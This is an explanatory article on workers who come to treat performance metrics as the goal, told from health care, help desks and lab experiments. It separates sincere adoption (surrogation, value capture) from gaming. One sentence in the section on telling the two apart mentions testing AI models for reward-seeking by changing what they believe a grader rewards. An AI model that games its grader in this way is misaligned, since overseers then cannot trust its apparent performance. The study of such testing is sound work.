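# Employees who come to treat performance metrics as the goal itself

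## What does it mean to treat a metric as the goal?

Organisations that cannot observe good work directly usually count something that tends to go along with it, such as how long patients wait, how many crimes police solve, or how many requests a help desk closes. Some employees manipulate these numbers, for pay or to stay out of trouble. Others adopt them sincerely, coming to value a number for its own sake or to believe that a good number is the same thing as good work. Sociologists were writing about sincere adoption by the 1930s, and accounting researchers and philosophers have since given it their own names. Sincere adoption is hard to tell from manipulation because both often lead to the same act.

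An emergency nurse might work in a hospital where patients must leave the department, for a ward or for home, within four hours of arriving. English hospitals have had this kind of target since the early 2000s. One patient, a man with chest pain, has waited three hours and fifty minutes. The blood test that should show whether he has had a heart attack will come back in half an hour. A general ward has a free bed, but the staff there would watch him less closely.

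If the nurse's goal is the patient's health, she keeps him where he is until his test result comes, even if he stays past the four-hour limit. If her goal is a short stay, she sends him to the ward now, and would do so even if nobody kept records. If her goal is a record that shows a short stay, she can also leave him in the cubicle and enter a departure time of three hours and fifty-eight minutes. If her goal is her manager's approval, her choice depends on the manager. She will move the patient or falsify the record for a manager who counts late departures and asks no questions, but she will keep him where he is if the manager has just dealt with a complaint about a hasty transfer.

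Now suppose the computer has mistakenly logged the man as already discharged. For a nurse who cares about his health, nothing has changed. A nurse who wants his stay to be short still hurries him out. A nurse who only wants the record to show a short stay no longer has a reason to hurry him, and one who wants approval has to guess whether her manager will find the error.

On most shifts none of this is visible. When she treats a sprained wrist and sends the patient home within ninety minutes, the patient is better off, the record is accurate and the manager is satisfied.

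### Metrics, purposes and gaming

A metric is a number that represents how well work is going, here the share of emergency patients who leave within four hours. A target is the level of the metric that managers tell staff to reach. The purpose is what the metric's designers meant it to stand for, in this case the patients' health. A proxy is anything that people measure or pursue in place of the purpose because the two usually go together. The four-hour share is a proxy, and so is a quiet waiting room, which a nurse may pursue although nobody measures it.

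A person values something instrumentally when she wants it for what it leads to, and terminally when she wants it for itself. The nurse may value short stays instrumentally because crowded departments are dangerous, and her manager's approval because she has rent to pay. In the strict sense, she treats the metric as the goal when she values it terminally. In a looser sense, she also does so when she values only health terminally but wrongly believes that a short stay and good care are the same thing.

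Gaming a metric means knowingly improving it without serving its purpose, in order to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. People often use the word even when the person doesn't know they are doing this. The historian Jerry Muller, on an LSE blog, applies it to professionals who maximise metrics "in ways that are at odds with the larger purpose", which would include a nurse who had never noticed any difference between the metric and the purpose. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates gaming from sincerely adopting the metric as the goal.

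Employees can game a metric in two ways, which an article in Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants in business, illustrates with an IT help desk. The managers want fast, reliable solutions to every technical problem, and they judge each technician by the number of tickets (requests for help) he closes per shift. Reporting distortion means falsifying the data behind the metric, as when a technician marks open tickets as closed or invents tickets. Operational distortion, a term the article takes from the accounting scholar Robert Bloomfield, means changing the work itself in a way that improves the metric but doesn't serve its purpose. The technicians pick out the easy tickets and leave the hard ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks, while the figures that reach the managers remain accurate. The article also describes a software company that measured programmers by lines of code. The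 company got long programs, some of them slow or full of bugs, and its programmers stopped helping one another.

In the emergency department, the false departure time is reporting distortion and the early move to the ward is operational distortion. A nurse could have many reasons for the early move, including a sincere belief that speed is good care. The false entry has fewer possible explanations, because a nurse who types it knows that the record differs from the facts. She could still be sincere in another way, if she has come to want a clean record for its own sake, with no thought of reward.

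### Goal displacement, surrogation and value capture

The oldest academic term for sincere adoption is goal displacement, the process by which a rule or means becomes an end in itself within an organisation. It comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. His essay on bureaucracy, which first appeared in 1940 and is included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), described how officials come to treat obedience to rules, originally a means, as an end: "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called the process familiar and credited earlier versions to Wilhelm Wundt, Max Weber and the psychologist Gordon Allport. His own *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) had already described groups whose members forget the original purposes and cling to the prescribed conduct.

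Merton was writing about rules rather than numbers. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole and then applied for American citizenship. Officials had nothing obvious to gain by refusing him, but they did so because the law required five years' continuous residence and the expedition had taken him out of the country, even though he was on a ship under the American flag.

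Surrogation is a term from accounting research. Choi, Hecht and Tayler coined it in *Lost in Translation* (2012) for managers who forget that a measure only represents something else, such as a firm's strategy, and who "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". In the usual example, a manager responsible for raising customer satisfaction begins to believe that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction.

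The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen introduced the term "value capture" in a 2020 book on games, and *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) sets out three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified version of one of those values, typically as a number. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. The paper opens with a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera with their friends because the evening would not add enough steps to their Fitbit step counts.

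Nguyen deliberately sets a high bar with the word "dominate." Someone who wants to be fit might follow a step count for a few months and then ask whether she feels any better for it. She is using the number as a proxy that she controls, and she can keep it, change it or drop it. A nurse who glances at the clock to see which patient everyone has forgotten is using it in much the same way, so she isn't a case of capture either.

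### Mistaken belief and changed desire

The most important difference among these terms is that surrogation is mainly a mistaken belief, while value capture is a change in what a person wants.

Treating a metric as the goal means wanting the metric itself to improve, which is different from mistaking it for a good measure of something else. A hotel manager might want contented guests and believe that the survey score shows how contented they are. If he accepts evidence that his receptionists beg departing guests for top marks, he will stop trusting the score and look for another sign of how guests feel, though what he wants can stay the same. The manager of a rival hotel has known about the begging for years and understands the survey's flaws well. She has no mistaken beliefs to correct, but she still wants the score to rise. She checks it on holiday, and she would be disappointed if it fell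 over a year in which guests were delighted.

He has only surrogation, and she has only value capture. An employee can have both, and each may well encourage the other, because people are more comfortable wanting a number they also believe in.

The published definitions are less clear-cut than this. Choi and colleagues include both a belief and a behaviour in their definition of surrogation, which is failing to appreciate what the measure is *and* acting as though it were the real thing. The manager of the rival hotel acts that way but understands the difference, so an observer who saw only her decisions could easily diagnose surrogation. Merton's account of goal displacement combines desire and belief. He wrote that sentiments shift from an organisation's aims to the details of its rules, which sounds like a change of desire, but he also thought that officials rarely grasp how badly the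 rules then serve the aims, which is a failure of belief. Goal displacement is best taken as a name for the process in an organisation, which leaves open how any individual's beliefs or desires have changed.

### Why Goodhart's and Campbell's laws leave motive out

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Most people know it in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will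 attract "corruption pressures" and distort the processes it should monitor.

Readers of Goodhart's law often attribute a motive to the people being measured. *Goodhart's Law* (2022), a report by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues for the American defence research organisation CNA, quotes Strathern's wording and explains it as an incentive to manipulate the measure for a reward. Goodhart does something similar in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), where he writes of people who adjust their behaviour to meet a target and of authorities who overlook this so that they can claim success. But he also calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship had then broken down. That breakdown was a statistical fact, regardless of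 what the bankers and their customers intended.

Indeed the breakdown can occur when nobody is up to anything. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and only the one they call adversarial needs a second party whose goals differ from those of the person in charge. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing but noise. Write the metric as

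M = G + noise,

where G is the true goal. Whoever selects for a high M selects for a high G and also for lucky noise. Suppose a ministry holds up as models the emergency departments with the best four-hour figures. If real quality and luck both follow bell curves and vary equally from one department to the next, a department that scores ten points above the average will, on average, be only five points better than average. No one there has fiddled a record or fallen in love with one.

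Campbell's word "corruption" sounds like an accusation, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify his law as adversarial because agents are trying to corrupt the measure. Yet the part of the law about distorted processes would apply equally to a hospital department where all the staff sincerely treated the metric as the goal and moved patients to the wrong ward in good faith. If a hospital's figures improve while its patients do no better, the result fits both Campbell's law and Goodhart's, but its managers still don't know whether their nurses are gaming the metric or sincerely believe in it.

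### Fear, obedience and half-belief

Few employees are pure cases, and fear is perhaps the most common complication. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) discuss Soviet production targets alongside Voltaire's joke that the British kill an admiral from time to time to encourage the others. A nurse who has seen a colleague publicly reprimanded because a patient left late may feel her pulse rise when a wait reaches three hours and fifty minutes. She wants to avoid blame and would have no reason to keep hurrying if the blame stopped, though her fear can feel to her much like caring about the four-hour target itself.

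An obedient nurse thinks ministers and managers should set priorities and she should carry them out, and she has no opinion on whether a four-hour target is good for anyone. If she values anything for its own sake here, it is doing her duty. She has not adopted the metric as her goal, because she would work just as faithfully to a six-hour target or to none. She is not gaming it either, since she seeks no reward and hides nothing.

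Self-deception is closer to gaming. The Strategic Finance article suggests that help-desk technicians who pick easy tickets may convince themselves that the number of closed tickets is what matters most. Such a technician knew better at first, and he still has the evidence, a queue of angry users with difficult problems, but avoids looking at it. Whether he now believes in the metric has no clear answer, though he would say he does, probably heatedly.

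Belief also comes in degrees and can vary with the occasion. A nurse may think that four hours is about right for most patients, be unsure about chest pain, and never settle the question because the shift is too busy. Nguyen describes a related condition he calls application capture. An academic may say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every paper she writes by its citations and the rank of the journal. Her stated values have not changed, but she now uses these measures to judge whether she is living up to them. Similarly, the nurse can truthfully say that she came into the job for the patients, then go home pleased with her day because nobody stayed past four hours. Nguyen classes this as value capture, since the metric guides what she does. It could equally be called surrogation, a mistaken belief about what a good day's nursing consists of. Nguyen adds, from his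 own observation rather than a survey, that many people whose values are captured began with a harmless proxy and found years later that they had forgotten what it was for.

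## How can sincere adoption be told apart from gaming?

Suppose a hospital pays its emergency nurses a bonus that rises with the share of patients who leave the department within four hours. Two nurses each send a patient with chest pain to the general ward at three hours and fifty minutes. One has come to care about the figure for itself, and the other wants the money. Their colleagues could watch them for a year without learning which is which, because anything that raises the figure also raises the bonus.

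A little algebra makes the problem exact. Write what a nurse is trying to increase as

U = gG + mM + rB,

where G is the purpose (the patients' health), M is the metric and B is the bonus. The weights g, m and r are how much she cares about each. If the hospital pays k for each point of the metric, then B = kM, and

U = gG + (m + rk)M.

Her behaviour therefore depends on the sum m + rk, and nobody can work out m and r separately by watching her. When k = 1, a nurse with m = 3 and r = 0, who cares about the figure and not about money, puts the same weight of 3 on the metric as a nurse with m = 0 and r = 3, who is gaming it. If both have g = 1, and the early move adds one point to M and takes two from G, each nurse gains 3 and loses 2, so both move the patient.

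If the hospital stops paying the bonus, k falls to 0. The sincere nurse still puts a weight of 3 on the metric and still moves the patient. The gamer's weight falls to 0, so she would only lose 2 by moving him, and she keeps him until his test result comes. Doubling the bonus would also distinguish them, since the gamer's weight would rise to 6 and the sincere nurse's would stay at 3. Researchers test for reward-seeking in AI models similarly, by changing what a model believes its grader will reward.

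Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a similar model of people who give blood or volunteer. An observer of one choice learns only the sum of three motives: the person's own wish to do it, the reward, and concern for reputation. Without a reward, the choice no longer depends on how much the person likes money, but reputation can still affect it. Likewise, the nurse's B can include praise and safety from blame as well as pay, and those may remain after the hospital cancels the bonus.

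The comparison works only for acts that raise the metric without serving the purpose, because a nurse who cares only about her patients will also keep treating sprained wrists quickly after the bonus ends.

### Five tests

Ending the reward is one of five changes that should affect employees differently depending on their motives. The table gives predictions for four nurses, each with a single motive, who have all been hurrying patients out before the limit.

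| What changes | Wants the bonus | Wants short stays | Wants a good record | Believes short stays are good care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital ends the bonus | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Nobody sees or records the stay | Stops | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| She can safely enter a false time | Falsifies | Still hurries the patient | Falsifies | Still hurries the patient |
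| Managers replace the metric and pay for the new one | Switches to the new one | Continues | Continues, if the old record survives | Continues |
| She learns that short stays no longer go with good health | Continues while it pays | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Hospital audits of hand washing come close to measuring what staff do when nobody is watching. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared the counts of known auditors with those of covert observers, mostly medical students, at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The study matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the required occasions when a known auditor was watching and on 55% when the observer was covert. Nurses dropped from 84% to 54% and physicians only from 68% to 57%, so the nurses'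 lead under open observation disappeared. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* found that the rate in a São Paulo intensive care unit was 40% when only sensors were recording and 65 to 71% when a human observer was present.

Much of that handwashing evidently depended on being watched, but some of the staff may have needed a reminder, which the auditor's presence provided. Washing when no one was watching doesn't show that staff cared about the hygiene score either, since they could have been doing it to protect patients.

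A sharper test is whether employees falsify the record when it is easy to do so. A nurse who wants patients' stays to be short gains nothing by typing a false departure time, so the test distinguishes her from a gamer, but it doesn't distinguish a gamer from a nurse who wants a good record for its own sake.

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports an experiment in which students overstated their performance more often when they had a goal to meet. The 154 students played seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. Some were told only to do their best, some had a goal of nine words a round, and some had the same goal with $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then marked their own work and dropped their workbooks and claims into separate sealed boxes. They believed nobody could compare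 the two, but a unique set of letters hidden in each workbook let the researchers match them. Students with the paid goal claimed success in an average of 13% of the rounds they had missed, compared with 8% for students with the unpaid goal and 3% for those with no goal.

Some people will falsify an anonymous record even when they aren't paid to. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this to the satisfaction of claiming to have reached a goal and the discomfort of admitting failure, and they found that students made more false claims when they had only just missed the goal. Refusing to falsify doesn't prove much either. Even when offered money, the students admitted most of their failures, and a nurse who would never lie on a form might still send patients to the wrong ward for a bonus.

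When managers replace a metric, employees who were gaming the old one switch to the new one for the money. Employees who follow instructions also switch, as do those who get attached to whichever metric is current, so switching doesn't tell these groups apart. Since 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British general practices for their scores on many indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure is under control. Health commissioners in Tower Hamlets, east London, let practices leave it for a local scheme without losing money. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that their scores on the old indicators fell slightly. Doctors who had cared only about the payments would probably have let those scores fall further. But most of the indicators describe care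 that a good doctor would want to give anyway, so concern for patients explains the small fall as easily as attachment to the scores does.

Showing employees that a metric no longer tracks its purpose distinguishes those who mistakenly believed it did from those who now value the metric itself. Suppose a nurse gives the metric M a weight of m for its own sake, gives the goal G a weight of g, and believes that each extra point of M brings b points of G. Without a bonus, her total weight on the metric is m + gb. A nurse with m = 0, g = 3 and b = 1 therefore hurries patients out as readily as one with m = 3 who correctly believes that b = 0. If someone convinces the first nurse that b is really 0, her total weight drops to 0, while the second nurse's stays at 3.

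One test is to show a nurse evidence that her metric doesn't track what it was meant to measure, then see whether she still pursues it. Any bonus tied to the metric has to be removed first, because someone gaming it for the money would also carry on. The evidence also has to convince her. People can be stubborn about a number they have worked towards for years, and a nurse who continues because she thinks the study was flawed still mistakenly believes that the metric works. It would be wise to ask her what she now thinks before drawing conclusions from what she does.

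### When behaviour outlasts the reward

Organisations often end rewards for their own reasons, and performance sometimes barely changes afterwards. In *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, Benzer, Young and colleagues (2014) followed 128 American veterans' hospitals that earned bonuses on seven measures of care until the bonuses ended between 2007 and 2009. The share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 64% to 82% under the bonus, and then to 85% after it ended. No measure fell by more than two points between the start and end of its unrewarded period, which lasted up to three years.

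Prompt antibiotics were meant to help patients, so the staff may have cared about that purpose all along rather than taken the measures to heart. Even if a measure had no such benefit, there would be several explanations besides staff taking it to heart.

Reputation is also a reward, so a manager who stops the payments but keeps publishing the league table has removed only part of the incentive. The veterans' hospitals still received their scores every quarter, and these still appeared in public reports. In *Financial rewards in pay-for-performance become less important over time*, Allen, Whittaker and Sutton (2016) studied how over 9,000 English practices responded to financial and reputational incentives across nine years. In the first year, a unit of financial incentive was associated with a gain of 0.66 percentage points in performance, and the reputational incentive had no clear effect.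 By the ninth year, the financial effect had shrunk to 0.22 points and the reputational effect had grown to 0.11.

Habit can also keep a behavior going. A nurse who has started the discharge paperwork at three hours every day for five years may continue without wanting anything from it. Benzer and colleagues suggest something similar for whole hospitals, where bonuses may have led to new clinical systems and standards of care that no longer depended on them. One way to check for habit is to block the usual route, for instance by changing the paperwork. Someone who wants the figure to rise will look for another way to raise it, while someone acting from habit probably won't.

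Employees may also keep pursuing a metric after its reward is removed because they expect the reward to return. A help-desk technician who thinks the bonus will be back after the next budget has good reason to keep his ticket count up, even if he cares only about the bonus. Observing him for longer helps distinguish this from sincere adoption, as does a credible announcement that the bonus has gone for good.

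People may also persist because they are trying to prove something about themselves. Psychologists have often measured interest in a task by whether people keep at it once the rewards stop. In the three experiments of *Ego-involved persistence* (1991), people whose self-esteem was at stake tended to persist longer than others if they had heard nothing good about their performance, but for less time if they had been praised. In the two experiments that tested for it, their persistence did not come with the interest and enjoyment that other participants reported. A nurse might work hard to meet the four-hour figure because she needs to know that she is good at her job, and ease off once a colleague she respects tells her she is.

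Laboratory researchers can control some of the incentives for gaming. In a chess experiment described in Strategic Finance, players kept favouring a crude measure of who was winning after their boss had stopped evaluating them, when doing so could only cost them money.

### What records, abolished targets and interviews can show

Administrative records are good for showing that a target affects behaviour. If departures cluster at three hours and fifty-eight minutes, staff are responding to the four-hour limit, but the records look the same whether nurses care about the figure or fear their manager. How nurses treat patients who have already stayed five hours is more informative. Those patients can no longer help meet the target or earn the bonus, so a nurse who still hurries them out probably wants short stays, while a nurse who is gaming the target turns to patients who can still leave in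 time.

Investigators can also find false entries in records if they can compare the records with independent data. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) mention in their review of 30 studies, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, that the blood pressures that counted towards doctors' payments were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and were at the payment target. That looks like gaming, although a doctor who simply liked to see a patient on target might also round down.

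Abolished targets are more useful, as long as someone keeps collecting the data. Scotland stopped paying general practices for meeting targets in 2016 but collected the figures for three more years, while England went on paying. Morales, Minchin and colleagues compared the two countries in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023). After three years, the recording of care plans for patients with serious mental illness was 40 percentage points lower in Scotland than it would otherwise have been. Recorded foot checks for diabetic patients were 23 points lower, and blood pressure control was 10 to 19 points lower, depending on the condition. Flu vaccination and the use of drugs to prevent blood clots did not change significantly.

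A doctor earned credit for a care plan by ticking a box, without having to show that the plan was any good. Doctors who had come to value the ticks for their own sake would have kept ticking, yet the share of these patients with a recorded plan fell from 65% to 24% over five years. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the ticking depended on the scheme, but much weaker evidence of gaming. Some doctors may have gamed the scheme by ticking the box without making a plan, while others may have stopped making plans, or kept making them and stopped ticking. Morales and colleagues think changes in record-keeping explain some of the decline, because prescriptions and laboratory results, which are recorded more or less automatically, changed little.

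The wider evidence has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues found that, across 31 indicators that no longer carried payments, recorded quality after three years was typically 12.8 points below the level projected from earlier trends. But the scheme counted a missing blood pressure reading as a failure to control blood pressure, so a doctor who only stopped entering readings would seem to be giving worse care. The average also doesn't show whether a few practices gave up entirely or many eased off a little. And when ministers abolish a target, as they did with English police targets, they also tell employees that it no longer matters, so an employee may drop it out of obedience.

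Interviews can reveal what people knew, which is often the missing evidence. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a member of an American hospital's infection-prevention staff described a nurse who spotted the auditors and went to warn her colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands". Hand-washing figures could not have shown this so plainly.

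People are less reliable about their motives than about their actions. Bénabou and Tirole point out that we remember what we did better than why we did it, and have good reasons to remember our motives flatteringly. Employees also know how others will judge them. In *Drivers of Public Opinion on the Acceptability of Distorting Performance Measures*, Bentley, Bloomfield and colleagues (2016) found that the public's view of distorting measures depends largely on how harmful it seems and how far it breaks accepted norms. An employee who has done it therefore has reason to say that it harmed no one and that everyone did it.

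The nurse may present herself as sincere or as coerced depending on who is asking. If a professional regulator asks why she moved the man with chest pain, saying "I thought the ward was the best place for him" changes the accusation from dishonesty to poor judgement. At a public inquiry into a failing hospital, saying "we would have lost our jobs" shifts the blame to her managers. Either could be true, so an interviewer will learn more from an admission that would not make her look better to anyone, such as that she continued her own tally of four-hour departures after the hospital had stopped counting.

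## What have laboratory experiments found?

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who earns money from a metric, stop the payments, and know exactly where the metric departs from the real goal. Accounting researchers have used this control since the early 2010s to study surrogation, in which people lose sight of the difference between a metric and what it represents. Their experiments suggest that working towards a number can distort people's judgement, and that some of the distortion remains after the reward ends. It is much less clear whether participants also came to want the number for its own sake.

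### Pay for one measure or several

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how managers' pay affects surrogation. They drew on the theory of attribute substitution, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out in 2002. According to the theory, people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a hotel manager may need to know which of two projects would please her guests more. She can't look that up, but she can easily guess which would raise the survey score more, and she will choose by the score unless something makes her stop and object.

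Paying a manager for her guest satisfaction score makes her think of the score even more readily. If her pay also depends on repeat bookings and complaints, she is less likely to mistake any one of the three measures for her guests' satisfaction, particularly when the measures conflict. Choi and colleagues therefore predicted that surrogation would be most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Their results supported both predictions.

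Gaming could produce the same difference. Suppose one hotel offers its manager a $900 bonus that depends entirely on the survey score, while another splits the $900 equally among three measures. A manager who cares only about money has three times as much reason to raise the score at the first hotel, even if she knows it is a poor measure of what guests think.

Choi and colleagues found better evidence of surrogation when the incentives changed. Participants kept favouring the measure after the incentive ended, and even when favouring it cost them money. Someone who was only gaming the measure would have stopped favouring it in the first case and avoided it in the second.

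The same researchers later looked for ways to weaken the effect. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation among managers who had helped to select the strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that flexible metrics also reduced it, but only under some business conditions.

### Betting for a boss who can't see the board

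The experiment that best separates gaming from mistaken belief is about chess. Jeremiah Bentley published it in 2019 as *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting*.

Chess suits the purpose because there are two common ways to measure who is winning. The material count compares the value of the pieces each side has left, ignoring where they stand. A pawn is usually worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, so a player who has won a rook and lost a pawn is 4 ahead. A chess program calculates the engine score, which also accounts for position, such as which side controls the board or has the sounder defence. The engine score is the better guide to who will win, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the material count in a few seconds.

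Bentley recruited experienced players and made some of them employees and others bosses. According to Strategic Finance, the employees went through three phases. In each phase, they studied ten boards, with the material count for each, bet on whether white or black would win, and wrote a few sentences to explain each bet. They bet for themselves in the first and third phases. In the second, they bet on behalf of a boss, who compared the bets of four employees and divided a bonus among them.

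The boss received a report of the bets and the material counts, but he never saw the boards, the engine scores or the results of the games. An employee who bet heavily on white when material was level might have spotted a winning attack, but the bet would have looked unjustified to the boss. One group of employees knew that the boss would also read their explanations, and the other group knew that he wouldn't.

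Two of the positions illustrate how Bentley detected bias. In one, the engine score was 4.34 and the material count was 4, so the leading side owed its advantage almost entirely to extra pieces. In the other, the engine score was 4.36 and the material count was 0, so the whole advantage came from position. The two leads are practically equal, and an experienced player who wants to win money should bet about the same on each. One who bets more on the first is giving too much weight to the material count. Bentley therefore calculated

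bias = average bet on boards with a material lead − average bet on boards with a positional lead.

The figures below are invented, to show how the measure works for one player whose boss cannot read his explanations.

| Phase | Bet on a material lead | Bet on a positional lead | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting for himself | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Betting for the boss | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Betting for himself again | 70 | 50 | 20 |

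This player started with a slight preference for material, as many amateurs do. The rise in his bias from 5 to 40 is operational distortion, because he changed his real bets, at the boss's expense, to look better on the boss's report. In the last phase he had nobody to impress and was betting only for his own winnings, yet his bias was still 15 points higher than at the start. Bentley counts those 15 points as surrogation.

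In line with this pattern, the real employees whose explanations stayed private became more biased when they bet for the boss. Their bias remained above its original level when they bet for themselves again, even though it now cost them money. The employees whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before, both while he was judging them and afterwards.

Both groups wrote explanations, but the boss would read only one group's, so writing out their reasons can't account for the difference between the groups. Boredom or tiredness is also an unlikely cause of the bias in the last phase, since both groups had looked at the same number of boards by then.

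Money doesn't explain the last phase either, since the bonus was gone, but habit might. The employees had just spent ten boards considering how each bet would compare with the material count, and they may have kept looking at the count first without changing their minds about chess. If asked, they might still have said that a strong position is worth as much as an extra rook.

Bentley observed the employees for only ten more boards after the boss had gone. The bias lasted that long, but it might have disappeared by the next day, or after the employees had lost a few bets. Strategic Finance therefore goes too far in concluding that such a bias is very hard to remove once an organisation has put incentives in place.

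### From gaming to belief

In the chess experiment, the employees first favoured the material count because the boss would judge them by it, which gaming explains well. They ended up favouring it even when they had no reason to. If the same thing happens at work, a nurse who starts moving patients early to protect her bonus might come to think that early moves are good for the patients. Gaming and sincere adoption would then sometimes be two stages in one person's career, and a manager who asked which was happening in his department could get a different answer each year.

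Bentley's analysis supports this order of events. He found that the incentive affected surrogation partly through the distortion, and that the effect was larger in people who strongly prefer to be consistent. Such people would be more uncomfortable betting one way and believing another, and could end the discomfort by changing the belief.

The group whose explanations reached the boss fits the same account, because those employees neither distorted their bets nor showed the later bias. But expecting the boss to read their explanations may have affected them in another way. An employee who has to justify a bet on white will look hard at where the pieces stand, and that alone might keep him from relying on the count. To rule this out, a researcher would have to get some players to favour material without leading them to neglect position, which would be difficult.

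Like the emergency nurse, the employees in this experiment were skilled, could see when the metric was misleading, and answered to someone who couldn't. If the nurse's manager sees only departure times, a patient who stays for four hours and twenty minutes looks like slow work. If the nurse can note next to the departure time that she was waiting for the blood test, she has less reason to send the patient to the ward early. Strategic Finance reports that managers at the IT help desk tried something similar by having technicians send short daily reports of their work. A technician could then explain that he had closed few tickets because he had spent the shift on a hard one. According to the article, the technicians no longer felt they had to concentrate on the easy tickets, though it gives no figures.

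### When nobody pays for the metric

Choi and colleagues found that pay made surrogation worse. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogation fundamentals*, found that it can also happen without pay. Giving managers a measure was enough to make them favour it, even when they had been told that it counted the same as other measures in deciding their pay.

This result suggests that abolishing bonuses may not prevent surrogation. A hospital that pays no bonus but displays the four-hour figure on a screen above the nurses' desk may still lead some nurses to confuse a good figure with good care. Gaming for money is also an unlikely explanation for the result, because the measure offered no special reward.

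Still, the participants may have been making a reasonable inference. Collecting data is expensive, and people know that organisations tend to measure what they care about. Suppose a new help-desk technician has two aims, speed and lasting repairs, and his manager sends him a weekly chart of speed alone. He might conclude that she cares more about speed and work faster to please her, while knowing that speed isn't the same as good service. He might do this even if told that speed has no special weight in his pay, because he may want her good opinion as well as the money. His choices would look like surrogation to an observer, but he would be doing what he thinks his manager wants.

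A researcher could check this by having a computer choose at random which measure each participant sees, and telling participants that the choice is random. They could then infer nothing from the choice about what anyone wanted. If they still favoured the measure they saw, that would be much better evidence that people can pursue a visible number in place of the goal behind it.

### What brain imaging adds

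If attribute substitution is the cause, a measure should be easier to think about than the strategy it represents. Some of the same researchers tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood flow to track brain activity. Psychologists already knew that some brain regions respond more to concrete words, such as "hammer", and others more to abstract words, such as "justice". In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) compared people's brain activity as they processed phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategic objectives.

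People's brains handled measures somewhat like concrete words, and strategies somewhat like abstract ones. The regions that were more active for concrete words were also more active for measures, and those that were less active for concrete words were also less active for measures. This supports one step of the theory, that measures are easier to grasp than strategies. The result is not very surprising, though, because "survey score" is a more concrete phrase than "customer satisfaction", and someone who never confuses the two would presumably process them differently as well.

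Their second result, which bears more directly on surrogation, is that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less of it. Black and colleagues conclude that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. They may well be right, but a correlation can't establish this, because surrogating less could instead make people think harder. A manager who already believes that the survey score is the same thing as customer satisfaction will find the question easy and answer it quickly, while one who sees that they differ has to weigh one against the other.

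Either way, the timing is some evidence against deliberate gaming. To game a measure, a person has to notice that the choice that looks good differs from the one that serves the goal, and then pick the one that looks good. That should usually take longer than not noticing the difference. The argument is weaker for someone with practice, since a technician who has picked out easy tickets for years hardly needs to think about it.

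### Cheap water and dirty water

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked whether an organisation's culture, as well as its pay, affects whether people treat metrics as the goal. He recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to stand in for managers. More than four in five had at least six years' work experience of some kind.

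Each participant played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant who had to cut costs by changing the chemicals. A consultant had proposed nine alternatives, which differed in how much they saved and how they affected the number of microorganisms in the water. All nine were within the acceptable range, but participants read a warning that lower-quality water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Akinyele measured surrogation by the alternative each participant chose, on a scale from one to nine.

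About half the participants received a fixed $5 for their decision, and the rest received a bonus worth 20% of the plant's savings. Akinyele also varied the description of the city council. Half the participants read that the council was rigid and that it wanted the largest saving within the permitted range, whatever the consultant's warnings. The others read that the council was flexible and that it wanted savings but would listen to warnings.

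| | Rigid council | Flexible council | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Share of the savings | 7.20 | 6.76 | 6.98 |

Participants who were paid a share of the savings made choices that averaged 2.4 points higher, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size less than once in a thousand experiments. Pay accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in people's choices.

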